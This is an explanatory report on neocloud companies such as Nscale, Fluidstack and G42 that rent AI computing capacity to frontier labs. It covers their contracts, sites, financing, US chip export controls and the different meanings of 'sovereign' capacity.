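# European and sovereign neoclouds that host computing capacity for frontier AI labs

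## What is a sovereign neocloud, and why do frontier labs rent from one?

A neocloud is a company whose main business is renting out data centres full of AI chips. The name distinguishes these companies from hyperscalers, the largest general cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which offer AI chips as one product among hundreds. A neocloud is called *sovereign* when the company or a government presents its capacity as belonging in some way to a particular state. The term has no agreed legal definition, and people use it to mean at least three different things.

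Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, run part of their work on rented capacity of this kind. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each deal with at least one of three young companies: Nscale and Fluidstack, which began in Britain, and G42, which is based in Abu Dhabi in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and has a cloud subsidiary, Core42. How far outsiders can supervise that capacity depends on the host country's law, what the host government has put into the project, and the conditions the United States attaches to the chips.

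### The layers of a cluster

An AI cluster is a set of chips, from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands, connected by a network fast enough for them to work on a single job, such as training a new model or running a finished one for users. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. They sit in racks in large halls, and a big cluster needs as much electricity as a city.

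Suppose a sovereign neocloud operates at Millbrook, an invented site outside a British town. A property company owns the land and building and holds the grid connection, a contract under which the network operator supplies up to 100 megawatts. If each chip, with its share of the cooling and networking, takes 2 kilowatts, Millbrook can hold 50,000 chips.

A neocloud leases the building at Millbrook from a property company for fifteen years. It buys the chips, mostly with borrowed money, and the lenders can seize them if it stops paying. Its engineers install the racks, replace failed parts and hold the administrators' passwords. A hyperscaler rents the whole cluster for five years. It is the anchor tenant, because the lenders would not have lent without its signature. A frontier lab runs its models on the cluster through an account with the hyperscaler. The lab may have no contract with the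 neocloud, and the property company may not know the lab is there.

Real sites combine these roles in other ways, and the combination can change. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that a joint venture between Nscale and the Norwegian investment company Aker would own a data centre at Narvik in northern Norway, and that Microsoft had signed a five-year contract to rent part of it. Six months later, Nscale (2026) announced that it would absorb the joint venture and so become Microsoft's landlord.

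Announced sizes also need some care. SiliconANGLE gave the Norwegian site 520 megawatts and 10,000 Nvidia chips, which is 52 kilowatts a chip, about 25 times the Millbrook figure. Either the power or the chip count is wrong, or the two describe different stages of the project. More generally, contracted capacity, which a provider has promised to a customer, can be far larger than active capacity, which is installed and in service. When Nscale amended its share prospectus on 12 November 2026, it reported $105.8 billion of active and signed contracts, of which about $6.4 billion were active, according to Dina (2026), in *Nscale's IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt*.

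### Why rent from a neocloud?

Hyperscalers own far more data centres than any neocloud, yet Microsoft is one of Nscale's largest customers. One reason is that a neocloud builds only for dense racks of AI chips, while a hyperscaler's halls must serve many customers with many kinds of work and are expensive to convert. Data Center Frontier's *The Evolution of the Neocloud* reports that many neoclouds have cut the wait between building and service from months to weeks, while hyperscalers' lead times in some regions run to several months.

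Those weeks can only apply to putting chips into a hall that is nearly ready, because a new campus takes years. Fluidstack hopes to cut that to six months by assembling data centres from factory-made modules, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI data center builder Fluidstack raises $830M at $7.5B valuation* (2026). This is still a goal, as Fluidstack's own website lists building a 250-megawatt data centre in six months among the challenges it is working on.

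Power is probably scarcer. A large grid connection can take years to obtain, so companies that already have one can sell access to it, and bitcoin miners have many. Nscale came out of a mining company, Arkon Energy. Its founder says in Computer Weekly's *Nscale explained* that Arkon started 2023 with 30 megawatts in operation and ended the year with a funded portfolio of 330 megawatts. Aker paid for part of its $285 million investment in Nscale with land at Narvik that has access to power (Aker, 2025).

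Renting also lets a lab leave the borrowing to someone else. If it built its own data centre, it would have to find the money years before the site earned anything. *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (Dina, 2026) describes an arrangement of this kind that Anthropic made in August 2026 for new data centres in the United States. The Australian financial group Macquarie and GIC, a Singaporean state investment fund, own and fund the buildings, and Anthropic pays rent and covers the local electricity bill. Renting appeals to hyperscalers for a similar reason, since it replaces a building they would own for decades with a contract that ends after a few years.

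The tenant avoids the construction debt, which the provider takes on instead. But accounting rules can still require the tenant to record a long lease as a liability, so it is a little too strong to call the financing "off the books". Nscale's debt rose from $78.9 million at the end of 2025 to $5.5 billion on 30 September 2026, according to preliminary figures that Dina reports. The tenant also takes on the risk that the provider never raises the money. Nscale acknowledged in its September 2026 prospectus that nobody had yet committed financing for its largest contract, which is with Anthropic (Rijo, 2026, *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*).

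A local provider can also give a lab access to a national market. Governments, banks and hospitals often want their data processed inside the country, and an established local company brings land, permits and introductions. Microsoft says it uses chips in the UAE to offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as its own, and works with G42 to reach public bodies and companies there. In Britain, OpenAI chose Nscale as a partner for Stargate UK, part of its Stargate data-centre programme, and the government promoted the project in press releases.

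Price gets more attention than it deserves as a reason for frontier labs to rent from neoclouds. Verdict reports that neoclouds are two to seven times cheaper than hyperscalers. Built In's *AI's Insatiable Compute Demand Has Sparked a Neocloud Gold Rush* cites analyses in which customers save up to two thirds. These comparisons mostly concern start-ups that rent a few chips at list price. A lab that rents a whole campus for six years negotiates its own terms, and the parties seldom publish them in enough detail to allow comparison.

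The line between neocloud and hyperscaler is not firm, and companies choose the label that suits the audience. In its March 2026 press release, Nscale called itself "the global hyperscaler engineered for AI infrastructure". Four months later, its Washington lobbyists described its business as "Neocloud company" in FGS Global's *Lobbying Registration* (2026). Nscale is a neocloud under the definition used here.

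### The four companies

Nscale is a London company that Josh Payne, its chief executive, spun out of the Australian company Arkon Energy in May 2024. Aker owned 22.68% of it in July 2026, according to FGS Global. Nvidia is its main chip supplier and a shareholder, though Nvidia's shares will carry no votes after Nscale's planned listing in New York, according to Rijo. Nscale's largest customers are Microsoft and Anthropic, and it has also signed up to OpenAI's projects in Norway and Britain.

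Fluidstack started in Oxford in 2017 as a marketplace for idle graphics cards, according to Huxiu's *Fluidstack 60天内估值翻2.4倍至180亿美元，Jane Street领投15亿美元融资* (2026). Its main recent backers are Situational Awareness, an AI-focused investment fund that led its July 2026 funding round, and the trading firm Jane Street, which led another in September at an $18 billion valuation. Fluidstack depends on Anthropic as a customer, and after the two signed a deal in November 2025 it moved its headquarters from Britain to the United States, according to The Next Web's *FluidStack is in talks to raise $1B at an $18B valuation* (2026).

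G42 is an Abu Dhabi technology group with close ties to the emirate's rulers. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also sits on the board, and the Abu Dhabi Media Office describes Microsoft as a minority shareholder. The American investment firm Silver Lake has also invested, and it lists the head of Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's state investment funds, as a board member. Microsoft and OpenAI are the most important frontier customers for G42's data centres.

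Core42 is G42's cloud services subsidiary. G42 created it in October 2023 by merging its cloud business, its research arm and an IT contractor (The National, *Gitex*, 2023). Core42 first targeted government bodies and large enterprises. Two years later, calling itself the "first UAE-based neocloud", it opened a service that lets any organisation rent Nvidia chips within minutes (Core42, 2025).

### Three meanings of "sovereign"

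Someone who calls computing capacity sovereign may mean that the machines are in a particular country, that people or institutions of that country own the capacity or can direct its use, or that only that country's courts and regulators can give binding orders about it. Capacity can easily meet one of these definitions and not the others, and companies seldom specify which they mean. Aker called Nscale a leader in "sovereign-grade" infrastructure without saying which country's sovereignty it meant. Red Hat, an American software company, came closer to the legal sense when it announced a partnership with Core42 and promised customers in the UAE that they would keep "jurisdictional control".

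Computing capacity can be sovereign by location and still be subject to foreign control. Microsoft's chips in the UAE serve customers there, and an Emirati regulator has authority over the site. But Microsoft, an American company, controls the chips, and the US government also has authority on some matters. Microsoft could bring the chips in only under US export licences, the latest of which the US government approved in September 2025 on the basis of what Microsoft calls "updated and stringent technology safeguards".

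Nscale has described itself as Britain's "only full stack sovereign AI infrastructure provider", and the British government has called it a home-grown success. Computer Weekly checked the company register in autumn 2025 and found that four of the seven directors lived in the United States and only two in Britain, while most of the data-centre capacity Nscale had built was in Norway. The board has since changed and now includes the former deputy prime minister Nick Clegg, but the case against calling Nscale a sovereign British provider has, if anything, grown stronger. A Norwegian company holds more than a fifth of the shares, and the Anthropic contract is for a campus in West Virginia (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*). British authorities can regulate Nscale because it is registered and has its head office in Britain, but that doesn't mean its machines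 are there.

Fluidstack has stopped trying. Its website advertises data centres "built in America", beside a US flag.

Under a strict reading of the legal meaning of "sovereign", hardly any frontier cluster outside the United States would qualify, because nearly all of them run on chips from American companies, and American law still applies to those chips after export.

### Why a US licence can apply to a chip abroad

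The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of advanced chips under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Most countries control what leaves their own territory, but BIS also claims authority over American goods wherever they are, and over many foreign-made goods whose makers used American technology, software or equipment. An Nvidia chip made in Taiwan therefore falls under the EAR even if it never passes through the United States.

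In the Millbrook example, shipping the chips from America to Britain is an export. If the neocloud later sells 5,000 of them to a buyer in Dubai, that is a re-export, and BIS can require a licence for it even though both parties are foreign. BIS can also require one if the chips stay in Britain but pass to a new owner. These rules fit remote access badly, because the customer uses the chips over a network without taking possession of them, and the chips don't move. BIS changed its treatment of remote access in November 2026.

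Whether a shipment needs a licence depends largely on its destination, and BIS sorts destinations into Country Groups. Group A:5 contains the most favoured countries, including Britain, Norway and most of the European Union. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The UAE was in neither group when BIS extended its licence requirement for advanced chips to the country in October 2023. A July 2026 rule has since allowed certain named companies there to receive the chips without a licence. The buyer's nationality can also matter, so a company headquartered in a D:5 country may need a licence even for chips delivered to it in London.

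The other thing BIS needs is a way to say which chips count as advanced. Its main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the bit length prevents a maker from making a chip look faster or slower just by choosing a different format. If the results differ between formats, the highest counts.

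For example, Nvidia's datasheet for the A100, a chip from 2020, lists 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992. On 8-bit numbers the speed doubles to 624 trillion, and the TPP is again 4,992 (624 × 8). Nvidia also lists figures twice as high for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros, but BIS doesn't count those. In October 2023 BIS set its main threshold at a TPP of 4,800, so the A100 falls just inside the controls.

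The A100 has since become a unit for measuring computing capacity. Microsoft says its September 2025 licences cover the equivalent of 60,400 additional A100s, but it planned to ship Nvidia's much more powerful GB300s, so the number of physical chips is far smaller.

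## What do Nscale and Fluidstack host for the frontier labs?

Most of the capacity that Nscale and Fluidstack have promised to Anthropic and Microsoft is for sites in the United States, and very little of Nscale's share was running in autumn 2026. In 2025, OpenAI announced one project with Nscale in Norway and one in Britain, but it has not become Nscale's tenant at either site.

Far more is public about Nscale than about Fluidstack because Nscale wants to list its shares in New York, which requires it to file a registration statement (Form S-1) setting out its accounts, risks and main contracts. Fluidstack is private, and most public information about its sites comes from its landlords, several of which are listed companies that have to announce large leases.

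### Nscale's order book

Nscale filed its S-1 on 18 September 2026 and an amended version on 12 November. Its headline number is total contract value, which is all that customers would pay over the full term of their signed agreements. Nscale also reports the part of that total from active contracts. The August figures below come from EconoTimes' *Nscale's Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026), and the others come from Dina.

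| Date | Active and contracted | Active | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $38.0 billion | $0.5 billion | 1.3% |
| 31 August 2026 | $103.4 billion | $2.6 billion | 2.5% |
| 12 November 2026 | $105.8 billion | $6.4 billion | 6.0% |

The active share more than doubled in ten weeks, but in mid-November 94% of the contract value was still for capacity that Nscale had not put into service.

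The active share is slightly higher when measured by chips rather than contract value. About 25,000 of 461,000 chips, or 5.4%, were active on 31 August. *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal* (Deutscher, 2026) treats the 461,000 as additional to the 25,000, but the larger figure includes the smaller. The two shares differ because the active contracts are worth about $104,000 per chip, compared with about $231,000 for the chips not yet active. Newer hardware or longer contracts could explain the higher value.

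Contract value is very different from revenue. Suppose the tenant at Millbrook, the invented site, signs for five years at $200 million a year. Nscale's method would add $1 billion to the total at signing, before any racks are installed. The contract would count as active once the cluster opened, though the tenant would have paid almost nothing. Nscale itself had revenue of $307.5 million and a net loss of $1.69 billion in the first nine months of 2026. 金融界's *行业风声鹤唳之际仍冲刺纽交所！“英伟达系”新云Nscale更新IPO招股书* (2026), a Chinese report on the amended filing, presents both figures as results for the third quarter alone, but subtracting the first half gives third-quarter revenue of about $167 million and a loss of about $670 million.

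The contracts are take-or-pay, so a customer owes money for the chips Nscale delivers even if it doesn't use them, but owes nothing for chips Nscale hasn't delivered. Microsoft's payments of up to $43.8 billion through December 2033 depend on delivery and service availability, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Passed on Nscale's Texas AI Expansion Option, Reuters Reports* (2026). That sum excludes optional extensions, so Microsoft could pay more. Nscale's contract total includes contracts for buildings that it has not finished and, in Anthropic's case, has not found the money to build.

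Megawatt figures can mislead in the same way. The Next Web's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO*, written before the Anthropic deal, puts Nscale's data-centre capacity "today" at 831 megawatts and its running chips at about 25,000. At 2 kilowatts each, those chips would need 50 megawatts, so most of the 831 must be power that Nscale has secured for later.

Anthropic's agreements, signed on 25 August, are worth up to $44.6 billion. Together with Microsoft's, they make up about 85% of the August total, leaving about $15 billion for all other customers. Nscale is also taking a stake in one of its smaller customers, the robot maker Figure AI, which has committed to renting up to 100,000 chips, according to Deutscher. Nscale is therefore helping to fund a company that it relies on for rental income.

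### Where the sites are

The table gives the state of each site in mid-November 2026, or at the date shown.

| Site | Tenant | Planned size | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narvik, Norway (announced as Stargate Norway) | Microsoft | 230 MW, with a further 290 MW later | Under construction; loans arranged for 108 MW |
| Sines, Portugal | Microsoft | 12,600 chips, then over 66,000 more | A Portuguese site was running in September; second batch due from late 2027 |
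| Loughton, England | None since October 2026, previously Microsoft | 50 MW, rising to 90 MW | No grid power before the 2030s |
| Stargate UK, several English sites | OpenAI, as planned | 8,000 chips, perhaps 31,000 later | On hold since April 2026 |
| Ward County, Texas | Microsoft | About 240 MW, 104,000 chips | Loans for the chips closed in August 2026 |
| Monarch, West Virginia | Anthropic | 460 MW of a 1,350 MW first phase | Power due from late 2027 or 2028; financing incomplete |

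The S-1 lists five facilities already in operation, and Deutscher places them in Ireland, Norway and Portugal. "Ireland" is probably a mistake for Iceland, where Nscale has a site at Keflavik. None of the five is in Britain, and Nscale shares four of the buildings with other companies.

### Narvik and Sines

Aker and Nscale announced the Narvik site in July 2025 with OpenAI as the planned anchor tenant, according to Bloomberg's *UK's Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025), and OpenAI made it part of its Stargate programme. The talks with OpenAI never produced a contract. In April 2026 Microsoft, which already had a $6.2 billion commitment at Narvik, also agreed to rent 30,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips there. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reports that this capacity was originally meant for OpenAI.

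Microsoft now rents Narvik, and OpenAI's part in it is indirect at most. OpenAI said in April that it was seeking access through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, as part of the $250 billion of Azure services it had already promised to buy. Particle.news' *Microsoft Secures Norway AI Data Center Capacity After OpenAI Pullback* reports that OpenAI preferred renting this way because it made more financial sense. If the two companies agree, OpenAI will have no contract with Nscale, like the frontier lab at Millbrook. No public evidence shows that OpenAI's models run at Narvik.

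SiliconANGLE gave odd figures for Narvik, 520 megawatts and 10,000 chips. The site list in Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding* helps to explain them. The 520 megawatts is the total for two stages, of 230 and 290 megawatts. The chip count was ten times too low, since the 230-megawatt campus has a target of up to 100,000 chips, according to Particle.news. That works out to 2.3 kilowatts per chip, close to the Millbrook figure.

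Nscale (2026) announced in May that five lenders had committed $790 million to its data centre in Narvik, Norway. *Latham Advises on Nscale's US$790 Million Norway Data Center Financing* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) gives the capacity of the financed project as 108 megawatts. The lenders may add another $790 million for a further 115 megawatts, but they have not committed to it. In November, *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt* (Seglsten, 2026) still described the Narvik site as under construction.

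Narvik is easy to confuse with Glomfjord, another Nscale site in northern Norway. Dina (2026) reports in *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale's UK data centre before IPO* that a Norwegian "flagship" is six months late and running at 6.4 of a planned 30 megawatts. That site is Glomfjord, which Nscale is developing for the Chinese company ByteDance. EconoTimes attributes the delay to leaks in the cooling system, local regulations and slow construction.

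Nscale installs chips for Microsoft to rent at a campus in Sines, on the Portuguese coast, owned by the developer Start Campus. Horta e Costa (2025), in *Microsoft to Rent Nscale AI Data Center Capacity in Portugal*, expected the facility to open in early 2026. The first batch is 12,600 chips drawing around 20 megawatts. If Nscale had installed all of them by August, they made up about half of its active chips. The Next Web (2026) reported in May that the next batch, more than 66,000 chips of Nvidia's Rubin generation, would start arriving in late 2027.

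### Loughton and Stargate UK

Nscale and Microsoft announced the Loughton site, in Essex, in September 2025 during President Trump's state visit to Britain. The Energy Mag's *Nscale's £2 Billion UK AI Data Center Reportedly Faces Grid Delay* reports that the site was planned to hold 23,040 Nvidia chips serving Azure customers in the UK. Microsoft had earlier said that more than 23,000 chips would make it the country's largest supercomputer. The planned opening slipped from 2026 to 2027 before the project fell through.

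Nscale's Loughton site had planning permission and an agreed 90-megawatt grid connection, but The Next Web's *Britain's flagship AI data centre can't get the power to switch on* explained that it had no timely date for receiving electricity. Nscale had expected power by the end of 2026. By October the date had moved to the 2030s, and Ingham (2026), in *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*, reported that Microsoft had ended its involvement. Microsoft confirmed this on 19 October, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026). Darren Hardman, Microsoft's chief executive for the UK and Ireland, linked the decision to Nscale's difficulty in obtaining a reliable power supply, according to 金融界.

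Nscale says it still intends to build at Loughton and is looking for other sources of power. It blames a London-wide grid problem that does not affect its other contracts. That explanation is partly fair, since no neocloud can build a transmission line, but Nscale had promised an opening date that depended on a grid connection it did not control.

In September 2025, OpenAI said it might take up to 8,000 chips from Nscale in early 2026, and perhaps 31,000 over time, at several British sites as part of Stargate UK. It paused the project on 9 April 2026, citing energy costs and unfavourable regulation, according to Tech Economy's *OpenAI Pauses 'Stargate UK' Data Centre Project Over High Energy Costs, Regulation* (2026).

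British energy prices probably don't fully explain why OpenAI paused the British project. Within days of that decision, OpenAI also gave up its direct rental at Narvik, in northern Norway, where electricity is among the cheapest in Europe. A decision to put less of its own money and credit behind new sites would explain both choices.

### Texas and West Virginia

Microsoft's largest site with Nscale by number of chips is in Ward County, Texas. In October 2025, Nscale planned to start the service in stages from the third quarter of 2026, but Computer Weekly gives the third quarter of 2027. The later date looks more likely for most of the cluster, because Nscale closed the $1.85 billion loan for the chips only at the end of August 2026 (Nscale, 2026).

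The Texas contract also gave Microsoft an option on another 700 megawatts. In November the Financial Times and Reuters reported that Microsoft had declined it. According to Reuters's source, Microsoft made the decision months before the S-1, and it did not affect the first 240 megawatts. EconoTimes reports that Nscale was discussing the spare capacity with several other large customers. The Financial Times estimated that the option was worth tens of billions of dollars, but the $43.8 billion order book did not include it.

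Monarch is a 2,250-acre campus in Mason County, West Virginia. Microsoft was to be its first customer too. In March 2026 Nscale (2026) announced a letter of intent under which Microsoft would take up to 1.35 gigawatts. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic became the tenant because Microsoft withdrew during the summer. The Next Web's *AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing* (2026) reported that Google had also turned down the capacity. Some later articles, including Dina's October report, still list Microsoft's letter of intent as current.

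Anthropic will take the first of three planned buildings, with about 460 megawatts and roughly a third of the first phase's capacity, according to Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale's $45bn AI compute contract*. Baxtel's *Data Center News* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic and Nscale were discussing a second building at a similar price. If they sign, Anthropic will have committed about $90 billion to Nscale, all for capacity in one county.

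Monarch will generate its own electricity from gas. Two pipelines run nearby, but the large turbines that power stations normally use have waiting lists of several years. Nscale therefore plans to link roughly 1,000 smaller Caterpillar generators into one power plant, according to The Information. The campus is due to start operating at the end of 2027 according to *Nscale bygger gigantdatasenter i USA med eget gasskraftverk for 640 mrd* (Sævold, 2026), while The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO* puts the first 2 gigawatts of power in the first half of 2028. These dates could both be right if some generators start before the rest.

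### What a tenant can do when a site is late

By November 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft had stepped back from five Nscale plans between them. The cost to them depended on how far the paperwork for each plan had progressed.

OpenAI had only held talks about Narvik, which committed neither side. Microsoft's letter of intent for Monarch went a step further, but such letters usually leave the main commercial terms non-binding. The Texas option was part of a signed contract that required Nscale to be ready to supply 700 megawatts if Microsoft chose to request them.

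Loughton is the exception because Nscale included the British site in the deal it announced as contracted in October 2025. Press accounts do not say whether Microsoft used a right to terminate or the two companies agreed to part. A binding contract of this type normally gives the tenant three protections against delay, which a dated version of Millbrook can illustrate.

Suppose the neocloud has promised to hand over the cluster on 1 January for rent of $200 million a year, but finishes on 1 October. The tenant pays no rent for those nine months, so the neocloud loses $150 million while still owing interest on the money it borrowed. Under the contract, it may also owe a penalty for each week of delay, often as a discount on later rent. If the delay passes a final deadline, the tenant can cancel, leaving the neocloud with a half-finished building, a debt and no customer.

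Nscale's contracts set delivery milestones and impose penalties for delay, and Anthropic may terminate part of its agreement if Nscale misses a stated deadline, as EconoTimes reports. Cancelling in part is more useful to a lab than cancelling everything, because Anthropic could keep the halls that are ready and drop those that are not.

None of these rights, including any discount, gives a lab the chips it needs. A lab that has planned its next models around 460 megawatts can't rent that much elsewhere at a month's notice. A hyperscaler with many sites can realistically cancel, but for Anthropic the right to cancel is probably most useful as leverage when Nscale asks for more time.

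### Financing and the state of the listing

Anthropic's contract is Nscale's largest and the hardest to fund. The full campus and its power plant will cost about $71 billion, including $47 billion for chips, according to planning documents cited by Stanciuc. When Nscale filed its S-1, it had no financing committed for the Anthropic agreements. Two months later, the campus still needed at least another $30 billion, according to Dina's report on the amended filing.

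Nscale can show lenders the contract, which can help it borrow. Its loans for Texas and for a site in Madison, North Carolina, total about $3 billion and have investment-grade ratings, which few young, unprofitable companies could get on their own credit. The lenders release the money in stages as Nscale installs equipment. But $30 billion is ten times as much, and Anthropic's promise to pay has value to a lender only once the building works.

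Nvidia has filled part of the gap. In September Nscale arranged $3.36 billion of convertible financing, which is debt that the holder can exchange for shares. According to the November filing, Nvidia's part was $2 billion, twice the amount in the first version. Nvidia does not have to give Nscale priority when chips are scarce. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on the day Nscale filed the amendment. Dina cites a report in The Information that investors expect Nvidia to make fewer such deals without him.

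After a company files an S-1, the US Securities and Exchange Commission reviews it, often through several amendments, before the company sets a price, sells the shares and joins the stock exchange. Nscale first sent the regulator a confidential draft in February 2026, according to Rijo, and has reserved the ticker NSCL. It hoped to raise up to $3 billion as early as October. EconoTimes' *Nscale Estimates Revenue at 14 Times Year-Earlier Level in IPO Filing* (2026) reported that the price range and number of shares were still blank on 13 November.

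Market conditions for Nscale's listing had worsened in the meantime. Dina writes that shares in CoreWeave, the best-known American neocloud, fell 25% in one week of October, and that the Australian neocloud Firmus cancelled its own listing for lack of demand. If Nscale's listing failed, the company would keep its contracts but have fewer ways to raise the money for Monarch.

### Fluidstack's American leases

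Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, starting with data centres that Fluidstack would build for it in Texas and New York. The first were to open during 2026. The $50 billion is Anthropic's estimate of its own investment, so it isn't comparable with Nscale's contract value.

Fluidstack rents most of its known sites from bitcoin miners. These are the leases the miners announced between August and December 2025, with the opening dates they gave at the time.

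| Site | Landlord | Size | User | Opening date given in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner, New York | TeraWulf | Over 360 MW | Not named | During 2026 |
| Barber Lake, Texas | Cipher Mining | 207 MW | Not named | First part in autumn 2026 |
| Abernathy, Texas | Joint venture of TeraWulf and Fluidstack | 168 MW | Not named | Second half of 2026 |
| River Bend, Louisiana | Hut 8 | 245 MW | Anthropic | First hall in spring 2027 |

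Anthropic did not name its New York and Texas sites when it announced them. The sites Fluidstack leases in those states are the obvious candidates, but Hut 8 was the only landlord to name Anthropic from the start.

Google backs all four leases. A miner has to borrow heavily to turn its site into an AI data centre, and its lenders want assurance that the tenant can pay rent for the next ten or fifteen years. In 2025 Fluidstack was too small and too new to provide that assurance, so Google agreed to cover its obligations up to a fixed sum if it failed to pay. The sum was $3.2 billion at Lake Mariner, and in exchange TeraWulf gave Google warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price) that would bring Google's stake in TeraWulf to about 14%. Cipher made a similar deal for a smaller stake.

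The guarantee lets the lenders treat the rent almost as if Google owed it. Google pays nothing unless the rent goes unpaid, and it does not have to record the site as its own data centre. It also has an interest in Anthropic's success, as an investor in the company and a supplier of its computing capacity. At least four companies are therefore involved in the site: Anthropic uses the machines, Fluidstack runs them, a miner owns the building, and Google guarantees the rent. Nscale has no equivalent guarantor for Monarch, which may be one reason the project's funding has been slow to arrive.

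In February 2025, at the AI summit in Paris, Fluidstack signed a memorandum of understanding with the French government for a one-gigawatt AI campus running on France's mostly nuclear electricity. The first phase was to cost €10 billion and open in 2026. The memorandum obliged neither side to build, and press reports in 2026 said that Fluidstack had pulled out to concentrate on its American work. Fluidstack also moved its headquarters to the United States after the Anthropic deal, which is consistent with those reports.

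### How much is in Europe, and why the rest is not

Anthropic's contract with Nscale is entirely for capacity in West Virginia and is slightly larger than Microsoft's. Europe would therefore account for less than half of the two contracts' combined value even if Microsoft rented nothing in Texas.

Chip counts give a closer estimate of Europe's share. In October 2025 Nscale (2025) announced about 200,000 chips for Microsoft in four countries. Texas, Loughton and Sines accounted for roughly 140,000, which leaves 60,000 for Narvik. Adding the later orders for Narvik and Sines, and removing Loughton, gives about 169,000 chips in Europe. The American total is 104,000 chips in Texas plus perhaps 184,000 at Monarch, if each chip there draws 2.5 kilowatts. Europe therefore has about 37% of Nscale's frontier capacity. Fluidstack's four leases add about 980 megawatts, all in the United States, which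 lowers Europe's share of the two companies' combined capacity to about a fifth. These are rough estimates of contracted capacity, and the combined share holds only if all four Fluidstack sites serve a frontier lab.

Every facility that Nscale listed as running in September 2026 was in Europe, although most of its growth is in the United States.

Power is the best-supported explanation. The grid could not supply either Loughton or Monarch in time. Monarch had gas pipelines and enough land for a power station, while Loughton, on the edge of London, had to wait in the queue for a grid connection. Ingham reports that contracted offers to connect large electricity users in Britain rose from 41 to 125 gigawatts between November 2024 and June 2025, and that data centres made up at least 80 of those gigawatts. Ofgem, the energy regulator, has proposed a refundable fee of £237,500 to £712,500 per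 megawatt to drive out speculative projects. A 90-megawatt site like Loughton would have to pay between £21 million and £64 million. The fee might shorten the queue for serious developers, but it would not provide the substations they need.

These companies can still get capacity in Europe. Microsoft added capacity at Narvik and Sines in the same year it left Loughton, turned down the Texas option and let its Monarch letter lapse. But Nscale has not offered any one customer hundreds of megawatts within two years at its European sites. The first building at Monarch alone is twice the size of the 230-megawatt campus at Narvik.

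Fluidstack's reasons are more commercial. The bitcoin miners with spare grid connections were mostly American, and the company willing to guarantee Fluidstack's rent was American too. Fluidstack's main customer had also publicly promised to invest in the United States. By contrast, a one-gigawatt campus in France had government support, but no frontier lab had committed to renting it, as far as the public record shows.

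The American advantage may not last in Texas, where Nscale and Fluidstack both have sites. In November 2026 the state's governor-elect pledged to halt data-centre approvals until the legislature had considered residents' interests.

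## What does G42 host for Microsoft and OpenAI?

G42 is building data centres in the UAE for both companies. Microsoft is to get 200 megawatts of new capacity, and OpenAI is to get a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, whose first stage is also 200 megawatts. G42 planned to start both by the end of 2026, but in mid-November there was no public confirmation that either was running. The AI services Microsoft already sells in the UAE run on its own chips.

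G42 is a private company and, unlike Nscale, has no prospectus that lists its contracts. Most of what outsiders know comes from press releases, interviews and anonymous officials.

### Who controls the group

Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, controls the company, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). He is the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president. He also chairs the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, which oversees AI policy in Abu Dhabi, so he helps set the policy G42 works under.

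G42 has two relevant subsidiaries. Khazna Data Centers constructs and owns buildings, like the property company at Millbrook, and Core42 rents out computing capacity, like the neocloud there.

MGX is a separate investment company that G42 and the state fund Mubadala founded in 2024, with Sheikh Tahnoon as chairman. Much of its money goes abroad. In July 2026 a consortium of MGX, the American asset manager BlackRock and others completed its purchase of Aligned, an American data-centre company, at a valuation of $40 billion. The buyers committed another $5 billion to Aligned (Rahman, 2026, *BlackRock-MGX consortium commits $5bn for Aligned Data Centres after closing acquisition*). MGX was also one of the first funders of OpenAI's Stargate programme in the United States.

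*OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI has signed agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, state investors and energy companies. Funds from the region were also discussing whether to join an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. If they invest, Emirati institutions will own shares in OpenAI as well as leasing computing capacity to it and buying its services.

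Microsoft bought a minority stake in G42 for $1.5 billion in April 2024 and received a board seat, which Brad Smith holds. The seat lets Microsoft see board papers and raise objections, but not outvote Sheikh Tahnoon. Microsoft is also G42's tenant and sells it cloud services, so it isn't a neutral observer on the board. As part of the deal, the two companies signed an assurance agreement on security and export controls after consulting the US and UAE governments.

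### The campus and Stargate UAE

The UAE and the United States announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, during President Trump's visit. G42 would build it on 26 square kilometres and operate it with American companies, using nuclear, solar and gas power. Its computing capacity is for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). At full size, the campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

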